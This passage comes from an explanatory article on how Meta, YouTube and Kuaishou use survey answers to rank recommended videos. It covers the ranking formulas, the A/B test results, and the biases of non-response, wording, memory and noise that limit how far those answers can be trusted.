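| Chance of watching to the end | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of a like | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a share | 4% | 3% |
| Ranking score from behaviour | 0.70 | 0.50 |
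| Predicted chance of a good survey answer | 30% | 62% |
| Ranking score with a survey weight of 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The prank video ranks first when only behaviour counts, but the repair video ranks first when the survey prediction is added with a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.5, the prank video would still rank first, scoring 0.85 to the repair video's 0.81. The two swap places at a weight of about 0.63.

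A platform can collect excellent survey answers and still change its rankings very little if it gives the answers a small weight. Choosing that weight is also hard. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise long-term retention. Testing each combination would require a large, long experiment, and estimates from past records are unreliable because users and sessions differ in ways the platform cannot observe.

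Bakhshi and colleagues were more cautious and changed the ranking score only when the prediction was fairly clear. A video with a predicted probability above 0.76 gets a fixed boost. One below 0.38 gets a penalty that grows as the probability falls, and everything in between keeps its old score:

- if p > 0.76, add α
- if p < 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)

With an invented β of 0.5, the prank video loses 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 and the repair video gains nothing, so their order doesn't change. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it would be correct. The target for the lower threshold was only 60%, so about four in ten of the penalised videos would have got a positive answer. The sliding penalty reduces the effect of these errors, since a video just below the threshold loses almost nothing.

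### Meta's User True Interest Survey

The User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which Meta announced for Facebook Reels in January 2026, adds a survey prediction to a much larger system. In a random share of viewing sessions, Meta asks people about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day on a scale of 1 to 5, weights them to correct for sampling and non-response, and converts each to a yes or no.

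Meta's research had suggested that how well a video suits a viewer depends on its audio, production style and mood, and on the viewer's reason for watching, as well as on its topic. Someone who likes cooking may want a calm demonstration but dislike a loud contest, although both would fall under "food".

Meta had previously inferred people's interests with rules of thumb based on what they had engaged with. Lv, Hogg and colleagues presented the full paper behind the model in September 2025 at RecSys, the main academic conference on recommender systems. They explain in the abstract that such rules sort videos into predefined clusters and easily get caught in a feedback loop. If a feed shows someone many woodworking videos, they will probably watch a few, and the rule will count this as evidence that they want more, whereas a direct question would let them say that they don't.

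Meta added a small layer to its main ranking model instead of training a large new model on the survey answers. The main model already predicts many kinds of behaviour for each user and video, and the layer takes those predictions as inputs, along with some new features describing the user, the video and the person's interests. This suits sparse survey data, because the main model has already learned from an enormous number of actions and the layer has to learn only how those predictions relate to the answers. However, the layer inherits the main model's weaknesses. It has little to work with when the platform has little data on someone's behaviour, and Meta lists people with sparse engagement histories among the problems it has yet to solve.

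Meta tested the model on survey answers and compared it with the old rule. *Accuracy* is the share of all videos that a method classifies correctly. *Precision* is the share of the videos it calls a match that really are one, and *recall* is the share of real matches that it finds. The three reported figures together imply that people rated about 39% of the videos as matches, so it is possible to work out roughly what each method would do with 1,000 videos:

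| | Old rule | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Videos called a match, per 1,000 | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly called a match | 178 | 260 |
| Wrongly called a match | 191 | 151 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rule was slightly less accurate than labeling every video a non-match, which would have been correct about 61% of the time. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

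Meta uses the model at both ends of the ranking process. In the final stage, UTIS runs alongside the main model, and its output is part of the formula for the ranking score. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. This only reorders the videos that reach the final stage, so it cannot bring back a clip about restoring old radios that the early filter discarded, even if the clip has a high predicted match.

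Meta therefore also uses UTIS in retrieval, the stage that gathers candidate videos. It reorders each person's list of inferred interests by the predicted matches and fetches more videos on the highest-ranked subjects. It also trains some of its retrieval models to reproduce the UTIS predictions from the final stage. This is called knowledge distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce a slower model's output so that it can screen far more videos.

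In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also says that people saw more niche, high-quality videos and fewer generic popular ones. It reports that retention improved but gives no figure for it.

The better ratings show that the predictions of Meta's model hold up in a live feed. But Meta trained the model to raise answers about interest, so a rise in those answers is the easiest test for it to pass. People might find that their feed matches their interests better and still feel that they spend too long on it. The increase in engagement doesn't show whether this is happening, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions get longer both when content is better and when it is harder to stop consuming. The gain in retention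 is somewhat more reassuring, since people in that model stay away from a platform that leaves them worse off.

### YouTube's valued watch time

YouTube asks viewers for an overall judgment of a video and combines it with the time they spent watching. The company had moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, after finding that people often clicked on videos that didn't match their titles. Views fell by 20% immediately after the change. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) explains why watch time was still not enough. Goodrow, who wrote the post and had spent over a decade building the system, admitted that he had stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or practising cooking.

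YouTube chose to count only "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time on the video as valued only if they give it four or five. It also asks them the reason for their rating, for example whether a highly rated video was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube then trains a model on the survey answers to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given, and checks its predictions against answers kept out of the training data.

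One simple way to apply this idea is to multiply expected viewing time by the chance of a high rating. A video that someone would watch for 20 minutes, with a 30% chance of four or five stars, scores 6 minutes. A video they would watch for 8 minutes, with a 90% chance, scores 7.2 and ranks higher. Multiplying makes the rating matter more for long videos, whereas in a weighted sum a good rating adds the same amount whether the video lasts one minute or an hour. This measure counts only four and five stars, so it gives no value to an hour of viewing that the user would rate three stars.

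Google's researchers have described parts of how survey answers enter a ranking system. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, presented a ranking system that learns several, sometimes competing, objectives at once. It consists of smaller networks called experts, and each objective uses a different mixture of them, so related objectives can share some of what they learn. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as documenting YouTube's "satisfaction objectives", which include predicted survey answers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020) describes a similar arrangement in a large industrial system. A model trained on survey responses estimates how satisfied each user would be with each item, and the ranking component combines these estimates with those of the engagement models.

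Survey answers can also change how YouTube interprets a person's other actions. Goodrow gives the example of someone who shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars. The system learns to give that person's shares little weight. A share would be much better evidence that a person liked a video if they shared only videos they loved.

YouTube doesn't rank videos by satisfaction alone. Some viewers report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company does not want to recommend those videos. It pays human evaluators to judge the quality of information in a sample of videos, trains a model on their judgements, and ranks videos lower if the model classifies them as borderline. This partly addresses the problem that people who believe a falsehood will rate it highly, but it replaces the viewer's judgement with the evaluators'.

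YouTube's current help pages confirm that it still uses surveys, although they no longer mention valued watch time. In "How YouTube recommendations work", YouTube lists satisfaction surveys among eight primary signals and says they help it understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". A page for video creators gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the system's two goals and mentions survey responses alongside likes, shares and comments. YouTube's *Recommendations* adds that the system considers a channel's reputation and quality. YouTube does not state on any of these pages how much weight a survey answer carries. Homepage recommendations rely primarily on watch history, so behaviour evidently remains central.

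### Kuaishou's satisfaction questionnaire

Meta and YouTube predict survey answers and pass the predictions to the ranking system. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou wanted to train the ranking model itself on the answers. They argue that a separately trained satisfaction model is slow to pick up new feedback, while their ranking model updates continuously as people use the app. They ask users "Are you satisfied with this video?", and users can choose "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". They included "Uncertain" so that people with no clear opinion don't have to invent one.

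For every survey answer there are more than 10,000 views, each with a record of watching, liking or skipping. If one model is trained on both kinds of data and all of it adjusts the same parameters, the survey answers will have almost no influence. If engineers increase the weight of each answer to compensate, a handful of answers could destabilise a model that serves hundreds of millions of people.

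Li and colleagues' system, EASQ, has a separate set of parameters for the survey answers. It uses LoRA, a common technique for adapting large language models with less compute. LoRA leaves a large table of weights unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables. A 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million weights, but a correction built from tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 has only 16,000, so a small number of answers is more likely to be enough to train it.

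Above this layer, the model splits into one branch that learns from behaviour and produces the ranking score, and another that learns from survey answers and produces a satisfaction score. Both branches use the main model's representation of the user and video plus the LoRA correction. Behavioural data update the main model but not the correction, and survey answers do the opposite. This lets the ranking branch use what the correction has learned from the survey without overwriting it.

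The satisfaction branch learns from pairs of videos. If people were satisfied with one and dissatisfied with the other, training pushes the score of the first above that of the second. A further training step then carries this preference over to the ranking branch. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of responses that people have compared. For a satisfying video x⁺ and a dissatisfying video x⁻, the loss that the ranking branch tries to reduce is

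L = −log σ(0.1 × [log(r⁺/s⁺) − log(r⁻/s⁻)])

r is the ranking branch's score for each video, s is the satisfaction branch's score, and σ is the function that turned z into a probability above. The loss falls when the ranking branch raises its score for x⁺ relative to its score for x⁻. Training adjusts the ranking branch slightly more when it separates the two videos less clearly than the satisfaction branch does. In ordinary DPO, s would come from a frozen copy of the model, which would soon be out of date in a feed that changes by the minute. Li and colleagues therefore use the satisfaction branch, which is constantly updated.

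When someone opens the app, only the ranking branch sets the order. There is no separate survey term whose weight engineers could adjust at that point. The survey's influence depends instead on two training settings, which makes the system quicker to absorb new answers than Meta's formula but harder to inspect.

In tests on past questionnaire data, EASQ beat the strongest alternative by about 3% on average across the usual measures of ranking quality. Removing the LoRA correction did the most damage. Li and colleagues then ran a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of the main traffic, in two settings within the app:

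| Change compared with the existing system | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Comments | +0.179% | +0.978% |
| Forwards to other people | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

These effects are far smaller than those Meta reports for UTIS, though the two companies started from different systems and measured different things. Li and colleagues interpret the longer viewing times as evidence of "sustained user value", which is more than a one-week test can support. People were a little more satisfied with individual videos and spent a little more time in the app. They answered the questionnaire about one video while it was playing, so their answers cannot show whether they wanted to spend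 the extra time.

Li and colleagues also checked that the answers were meaningful by comparing them with behaviour. Videos that people called satisfying drew more engagement than average, and those they called dissatisfying drew less. This agreement suggests that people weren't answering at random, but the cases where answers and behaviour disagree matter more.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same company, meant to find such cases without surveying users. Predictions about a user's behaviour often conflict. For example, a video might rank near the top of the candidates by expected watch time and near the bottom by expected likes. The model produces a score for each video and a measure of how uncertain that score is, and it learns to assign higher uncertainty where the predictions conflict more. Training then concentrates on pairs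 of videos with high uncertainty, because easy pairs would otherwise dominate.

Shao and colleagues report that their method improved both EASQ and an earlier ranking model trained only on behaviour, and brought the results closer to users' questionnaire answers. Conflicts between predictions can be measured for every video, so sparse data are not an obstacle. However, a conflict shows only that behaviour is ambiguous. If someone is likely to watch a video to the end but unlikely to like it, they may be hooked against their better judgement, or they may simply never press the like button. Distinguishing these cases still requires an answer from the user.

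### Asking about interests instead of videos

Language models can also help surveys get more out of each answer by asking about a group of videos at once. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a survey of thousands of people in the United States who had used a video platform in the previous week. The researchers grouped each person's recent viewing into clusters of similar videos and had a language model write a short label for the interest behind each cluster. They then showed the person three videos from a randomly chosen cluster and asked how closely the label summarised the videos and how interested the person was in seeing more.

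Over 80% said that the label fitted what they had watched very or extremely closely, and 71% expressed a strong interest in more videos on the subject. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% found the label accurate but were not strongly interested in more. A system that relied on viewing history alone would have kept recommending videos on those subjects.

The language model in this study wrote part of the question, and people still supplied the answers. This may avoid a problem raised at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Participants there discussed letting users tell an AI assistant in their own words what they would like to see, but doubted that many would write full sentences when so few use even a "see less" button. Users can judge a ready-made label with a single tap. However, the labels come from videos they have already watched, so the platform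 can more easily use this method to correct its picture of their known interests than to discover new ones.

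## How far the answers can be trusted

A survey prediction model passes on the errors in the answers it learns from. Random errors, such as a tap on the wrong star, largely cancel out when a platform collects many answers. If the errors are biased in one direction, collecting more answers makes the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

### Who answers

Users of a large Google recommender system answered about 2% of its satisfaction surveys. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou and colleagues showed that satisfied users were more likely to answer, so the responses overstated users' satisfaction. This is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

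Suppose a platform has 800 light users, of whom 50% are satisfied, and 200 heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied. Light users answer 2% of the time and heavy users 10%.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 400 | 160 | 560 (56%) |
| Answers | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 8 | 16 | 24 (67%) |
| Weight of each answer | 50 | 10 | |
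| "Satisfied" answers after weighting | 400 | 160 | 560 (56%) |

Heavy users are a fifth of the population but give more than half of the answers, which raises measured satisfaction from 56% to 67%. To correct this, the platform uses inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by that person's chance of answering. A light user's answer counts 1/0.02 = 50 times and a heavy user's 1/0.10 = 10 times, which brings the estimate back to 56%.

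A real platform has to estimate how likely people are to answer a survey. Google's researchers trained one neural network to predict both how satisfied a person would be with an item and how likely they were to answer a survey about it. The network learned to predict satisfaction from the answers, and response rates from every survey that people saw, including those they ignored. Answers counted for more in the satisfaction training when the person had been unlikely to respond.

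Some of these weights would be very large. An answer from someone with a 0.1% chance of responding would count 1,000 times, so a single careless tap could distort the model. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore capped the weights, which makes the model more stable but leaves some of the bias. If the platform in the example capped its weights at 30, it would estimate satisfaction at 59%.

Weighting made Google's predictions more accurate where people rarely answered and no less accurate elsewhere. In a live A/B test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among users who answered the fewest surveys and rose slightly among those who answered the most. However, the researchers could check predicted ratings only against answers people gave, so the accuracy test doesn't measure how well the model predicts the ratings of people who never respond.

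Weighting also fails when satisfaction itself affects who answers and the platform's other data do not capture that effect. Suppose that satisfied light users answer 3% of the time and dissatisfied ones 1%. Light users as a group still answer 2% of the time, so each answer still counts 50 times. But 12 of their 16 answers now come from satisfied people, and the weighted estimate is 76%, hardly better than the raw figure of 78%. To discover this, the platform would need answers from people who had ignored the survey, which it could get by, for example, paying a random sample of them to respond.

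A randomised experiment doesn't solve the problem, because people still decide whether to answer, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with a feed, whether they see the old version or the new one. If the new version makes dissatisfied users half as likely to answer, measured satisfaction rises to 75% although nobody's opinion has changed. The paper proposes ways to adjust for such differences in response, and argues that a simple regression controlling for users' characteristics may sometimes work as well as more elaborate methods.

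Low response rates can also give people with an agenda more influence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms counter strategic blocking and reporting by limiting how much these signals count or by giving users trust scores. Random surveys are harder to exploit because users cannot choose to be asked. But suppose 1% of users want to suppress a rival's posts and answer every survey they see, while everyone else answers 2% of the time. That 1% then supplies about a third of the answers. Weighting would bring their share back to 1% if the platform had noticed how often they respond.

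Higher response rates would reduce these problems but are hard to achieve. POPROX, a research project funded by the US National Science Foundation, has been emailing subscribers personalised selections of Associated Press stories since January 2025. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, explain that many subscribers read only the headlines, so their clicks don't show whether they are satisfied. The project therefore sends a short weekly survey on a five-week cycle. Four surveys cover different aspects of the reader's experience, and the fifth covers personality or demographics. To save time, POPROX measures each aspect with a single question.

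Very few POPROX subscribers have responded to the surveys, even though all of them had agreed to take part in research. Higley and colleagues are considering incentives. If readers who never click also ignore the surveys, the researchers will still know little about them.

Asking users for feedback more often would add to their burden. A platform can measure this burden with an A/B test that asks only some users for feedback, as Amazon did with its voice assistant in *When a voice assistant asks for feedback*.

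### How the question is worded

Questions that are easy to answer favorably, such as whether a video was "worth your time", get mostly high ratings. YouTube's scale of one negative and four positive options can spread those ratings out, but it also changes what the words mean. "Good" is the second-worst option, just above "not good", so someone who was mildly pleased may pick "very good" to avoid sounding critical. A report that 80% of viewers rated a video "very good" or better is hard to interpret without knowing the other options.

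A small change in wording can also change what a question is about. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that people gave quite different answers when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. They had also found quite different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like these to avoid certain biases, since a person who doesn't want to admit to being angry may be willing to say that other people would be. But the indirect question also measures what someone believes about others, and that belief may be wrong. The difference between answers to the direct and indirect questions therefore cannot show how many people were hiding their own anger. A platform deciding whether to show someone a post would do better to ask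 about that person's own reaction, though the indirect question may be more useful for finding inflammatory posts.

People also sometimes describe the person they would like to be. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. They take the lists as evidence of what people think they *should* watch. A list might also be a sincere plan that someone is too tired to follow after work.

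Asking people about a film they have watched avoids part of this problem, because they judge the film and not their intentions. But they may still give a worthy documentary an extra star because they feel they ought to have enjoyed it, or rate a political video by which side it supports.

### What people remember

Someone who rates an evening of scrolling has to turn dozens of experiences into one answer. Experiments on memory suggest that people don't do this by adding up the good and bad moments.

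In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students short, plotless film clips. Some were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and others were distressing, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how they felt. Afterwards, they rated their overall pleasure or discomfort on a line equivalent to a scale of 0 to 100.

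| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant clips: average length | 37 seconds | 111 seconds |
| Pleasant clips: overall pleasure | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Distressing clips: average length | 29 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Distressing clips: overall discomfort | 55.2 | 65.3 |

Tripling the length of the pleasant clips made no reliable difference to their ratings. The students rated the longer distressing clips worse, but they had also felt worse as those clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman accounted for the most intense moment and the last ten seconds, length had almost no additional effect on the ratings of either kind of clip. They call this duration neglect. Under the peak-end rule, the most intense moment and the ending largely determine the overall rating. The rule fitted the pleasant clips better, because the ending of a distressing clip did little to help predict its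 rating once the researchers knew its worst moment.

A second experiment that year, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), tested whether people would choose more pain if it ended better. In one trial, 32 men held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Most of the men knew it had lasted longer. Of the 21 who had felt a clear improvement at the end, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 men were almost evenly split.

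In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of later research, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that the peak-end effect was large, robust and stronger than the effect of duration.

Neglecting duration is not always a mistake. Someone who is asked how painful a medical procedure was can reasonably describe how bad the pain got and not how long it lasted. But neglecting duration matters when a platform wants to know whether people spent too long on an app. Suppose someone watches three videos and enjoys them 5, 9 and 7 out of 10. If their rating of the session is the average of the peak and the end, it will be 8. If they then watch six more videos that they enjoy only 3 out of 10, and finish with another 7, their rating will still be 8.

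Such answers would undermine the test Kleinberg and colleagues propose, in which a platform looks for compulsive use by checking whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. The way a session ends could also distort its rating. People may tend to leave when a video fails to hold their attention, so many good sessions could end badly.

Asking whether a session was "worth your time" might prompt people to consider how long it lasted. Fredrickson and Kahneman attribute duration neglect to a lack of attention to time, and suggest that people might consider duration if a question drew attention to it. Kahneman and colleagues also think that duration could matter when an experience lasts much longer than expected. Someone who meant to check a feed for five minutes and stayed for two hours may therefore remember the length very well, while an unplanned extra ten minutes is easier to overlook.

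Memory seems to be more reliable over a single day. *How was your day?* (Neubauer and colleagues, 2020) compared how adults rated their feelings during the day with how they rated them at the end of it. The ratings agreed fairly well, and both distinguished good days from bad ones. People remembered their negative feelings as stronger than they had reported at the time, and their memories were slightly biased towards the worst and most recent ones. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested the peak-end rule in everyday life and found that the size of the effect depended on whether people gave a global judgement or a more specific one. A platform might therefore get better answers by asking about particular parts of a session than about the whole session.

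### Asking at once or later

If a platform waits before asking about a video, people may rate the idea of it instead of what it was like to watch. Fredrickson and Kahneman found signs of this when they showed the same clips to 96 other students, who ranked them at the end of the session. Half knew about the ranking in advance and could judge the clips as they watched, while the others had to rely on memory.

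Both groups put the distressing clips in a similar order, but they differed more on the pleasant ones. Students who relied on memory ranked a clip of a puppy playing with a flower higher than the other group did, and waves breaking on a beach lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that a puppy with a flower sounds more appealing than waves on a beach, even if the waves were more pleasant to watch. The link between the length of the distressing clips and their rankings was also weaker in the memory group, though the evidence for this difference was marginal.

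Some platforms ask users about a whole session at the start of the next one, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This gives people time to reflect, and any guilt they felt when they put the phone down may have faded. But people who were so unhappy that they never came back are never asked, so a platform's ratings could improve when it drives dissatisfied users away.

The best time to ask depends on what the platform wants to know. It should ask straight away whether a video was funny, but it should probably wait before asking whether people regret an evening of scrolling, and send that question by email or notification so that people who have stopped using the app can also answer. It could also vary the delay at random. If people rated the same kind of session lower when asked a day later, that would suggest the immediate answers were missing some regret.

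### How much time people think they spent

People are also poor at estimating how much they use digital media. *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both asked people about their use and recorded it automatically. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, the correlation between estimates and records was 0.38, which means that differences in reported use account for only about 14% of the differences in recorded use.

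People's average estimate of their use was within 5% of the recorded average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so a platform could not correct the estimates by raising or lowering them all. Parry and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used a device and on their well-being. They also caution that the records can be wrong, for instance if software counts an app running in the background as active use.

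People's errors in estimating how long they spent on a platform matter even though the platform has its own records, because they affect answers about how much time people *wanted* to spend. Suppose someone uses an app for 60 minutes, thinks it was 90, and says they would have liked to spend 30 minutes less. So they wanted to spend 60 minutes, which is what they actually spent. If the platform subtracts 30 from its own figure, it will wrongly conclude that they wanted only 30 minutes and that half of their use was unwanted. Showing people their recorded time first would prevent this mistake and might also reduce duration neglect.

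Questionnaires about problematic use, such as difficulty stopping, correlated even more weakly with recorded use, at 0.25. This may be because some people feel out of control after half an hour a day while others are content with three hours, and because people overestimate how addicted they are. The questionnaires can still be useful, but a platform should not treat a high score as evidence of heavy use.

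### Inconsistent ratings

People do not always rate an item the same way twice. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, treated these inconsistencies as noise in the data that recommender systems learn from. Later that year, in *Rate it again*, they and Nava Tintarev proposed asking users to rate items again to remove some of this noise before training a model.

Noise in users' ratings limits how accurately any algorithm can predict them. Suppose someone is equally likely to give a film four stars or five, depending on their mood. The best prediction is 4.5, and it will be wrong by half a star every time. Researchers call the lowest error that any algorithm can be expected to reach the "magic barrier". *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* estimates it for a commercial film recommendation site by measuring how inconsistently users rated films.

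One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted and actual answers had a correlation of about 0.2. Random error in people's answers limits how high this correlation can be. If two answers from the same person about the same video had a correlation of 0.5 and their errors were random, the predictions of a model that knew the person's settled opinion perfectly would still have a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with a single answer. For noise alone to reduce a perfect model's correlation to 0.2, repeated answers would have to correlate at just 0.04, which would make them almost meaningless.

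Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the figure is so low. The model may lack information about the viewer or the video. The feed may also have filtered out most of what people would dislike, leaving videos that are harder to tell apart.

Asking several questions about the same thing reduces noise. If single answers have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for one answer. But longer surveys put people off, and POPROX gave up this advantage by using one question per topic. A platform with many users can instead ask each person one question and average across people. This gives a good estimate of how viewers in general feel about a video, but not of how one person feels.

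### Explaining a preference

People can know that they like something without knowing why. Morewedge and colleagues compare preferences to perception. We can see that a salad is green without knowing how our visual system detects the colour, and we can tell that we prefer one plate of nachos to another without knowing what process produced that preference. They conclude that platforms should not entirely replace behavioural data with what people say they want.

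People can usually report whether they enjoyed a video, but when asked why, they may give a plausible reason that had little to do with their reaction. A viewer might credit a cooking video's clear instructions when they actually enjoyed the presenter's voice. A platform that used this answer to choose recommendations could suggest other videos with clear instructions but presenters the viewer finds dull.

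The reasons YouTube's viewers and Facebook's paid panelists gave for their ratings can still suggest ideas that engineers would not have thought of, but engineers should test those ideas before building them into a feed. For example, they could recommend cooking videos that differ in presenter and clarity and see which ones the viewer rates highly.

People may not know the answer when a question asks them to predict their own behaviour. Meta, for example, asks whether they would come back for more posts like the one they have just seen. The platform can check these predictions by seeing who returns, but it has no such check on answers about whether an evening was well spent.

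Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining stated preferences with behaviour and looking at where the two disagree. If someone rates documentaries highly but never finishes them, the ratings may be aspirational, or the documentaries may be good but too demanding for a weekday evening. The platform could recommend a shorter one, or wait until the weekend, and then ask the person again.

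## What platform experiments found

Before adopting a survey signal, a platform can try it in an A/B test. Companies publish few of these tests and choose which ones to publish. Most other evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents and from two workshops where staff from several platforms discussed what they had learned. The most detailed published test is Meta's study of "Retentive Relevance", its name for the question about whether people would come back for more posts like the one they had just seen.

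### Which question predicts return

In December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed viewers of recommended videos in 18 countries. They asked three questions separately, under the same conditions:

| Measure | What people rated | Scale | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely they were to return "to view more posts like this" | Very likely to very unlikely | 63,708 |
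| Interest match | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | A great deal to not at all | 58,872 |
| Worth your time | "Was this video worth your time?" | Completely to not at all | 76,263 |

The answers overlapped a good deal. When the researchers averaged each person's answers within a topic, the return question had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest match. For subjects such as learning and DIY, the return question correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest match (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interest match (0.65, compared with 0.51).

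The researchers then trained a model to predict who would come back the next day. To count as returning, a person had to watch more than a minimal number of recommended videos, so opening the app by accident didn't qualify. The first version of the model used 28 days of past engagement, activity on the same day, the person's response to the video, its topic and creator, and the person's age group and time on the platform. Bakhshi and colleagues compared it with three other versions, each of which added the answer to one survey question. They trained each version on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test set.

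| Information given to the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Return question | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who didn't, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the return question made a statistically significant difference. With it, the model classified 50 more people correctly in every 1,000. Among "low-signal" users, who have little past engagement, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

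A survey question about whether users expect to return has an obvious advantage when the test is whether they do. Someone who opens the app every evening can truthfully answer "very likely" whatever they have just watched, so the answer may reflect their habits more than the video. Accounting for the 28 days of past activity should remove part of this problem, but low-signal users have little past activity. Free time could have a similar effect, because people with more of it may both expect to return and do so. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) gives free time as an example of why short-term measures and long-term use can be correlated without one causing the other. The paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who broadly agreed that platforms should expect this bias whenever they learn from ordinary user data instead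 of experiments.

"Worth your time" may have failed the test because it measures whether one video was worth watching, which should have little effect on whether a person opens an app the next day. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, but only the return question improved the predictions. The improvement therefore probably came from the part of the return answers least related to whether the video was worthwhile.

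Bakhshi and colleagues also found that answers to the return question shared little information with likes, shares and other engagement. They conclude that the answers contain information that engagement does not fully capture. The low overlap is weak evidence for this by itself, since random answers would overlap even less. But the answers also improved predictions of who came back, which random answers would not have done.

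### Two weeks in a live feed

Meta then used predicted answers to the return question in ranking, with the boosts and penalties described earlier. The A/B test ran for 14 days, and Bakhshi and colleagues reported the changes that were statistically significant:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
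| Like rate | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The units are unclear. The paper's table has a percent sign above these figures, but the note beneath it gives them as percentage points. Percentages seem more likely, because sessions per user is a count and can't change by percentage points. Reported content also could have fallen by 1.36 percentage points only if users had been reporting at least 1.36% of content.

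If the figures are percentages, the gain in sessions is about one extra visit for every 3,300, or one in just under two years for someone who opens the app five times a day. Small gains like this matter to companies with hundreds of millions of users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a 0.1% rise in active users at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, as a significant lift. Kuaishou's satisfaction questionnaire raised its retention measure by about 0.04%. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) estimates that a feed ranked by engagement typically has 1% to 9% more daily active users in the long run than a chronological one. The survey signals in these tests are small adjustments to feeds that still depend mainly on behaviour.

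The drops in reports and negative feedback are larger and more precisely measured. But the survey prediction model's inputs include signs that a person will respond badly to a video. Ranking such videos lower will reduce bad responses almost automatically, so Meta might have achieved some of the same reduction without a survey.

Meta compared the new ranking only with its existing system, not with a feed that used predicted "worth your time" answers, so the live test cannot show that the return question is the better ranking signal. Bakhshi and colleagues report no effect on time spent, and they did not ask either group whether they were happier with their feed.

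### Facebook's internal tests

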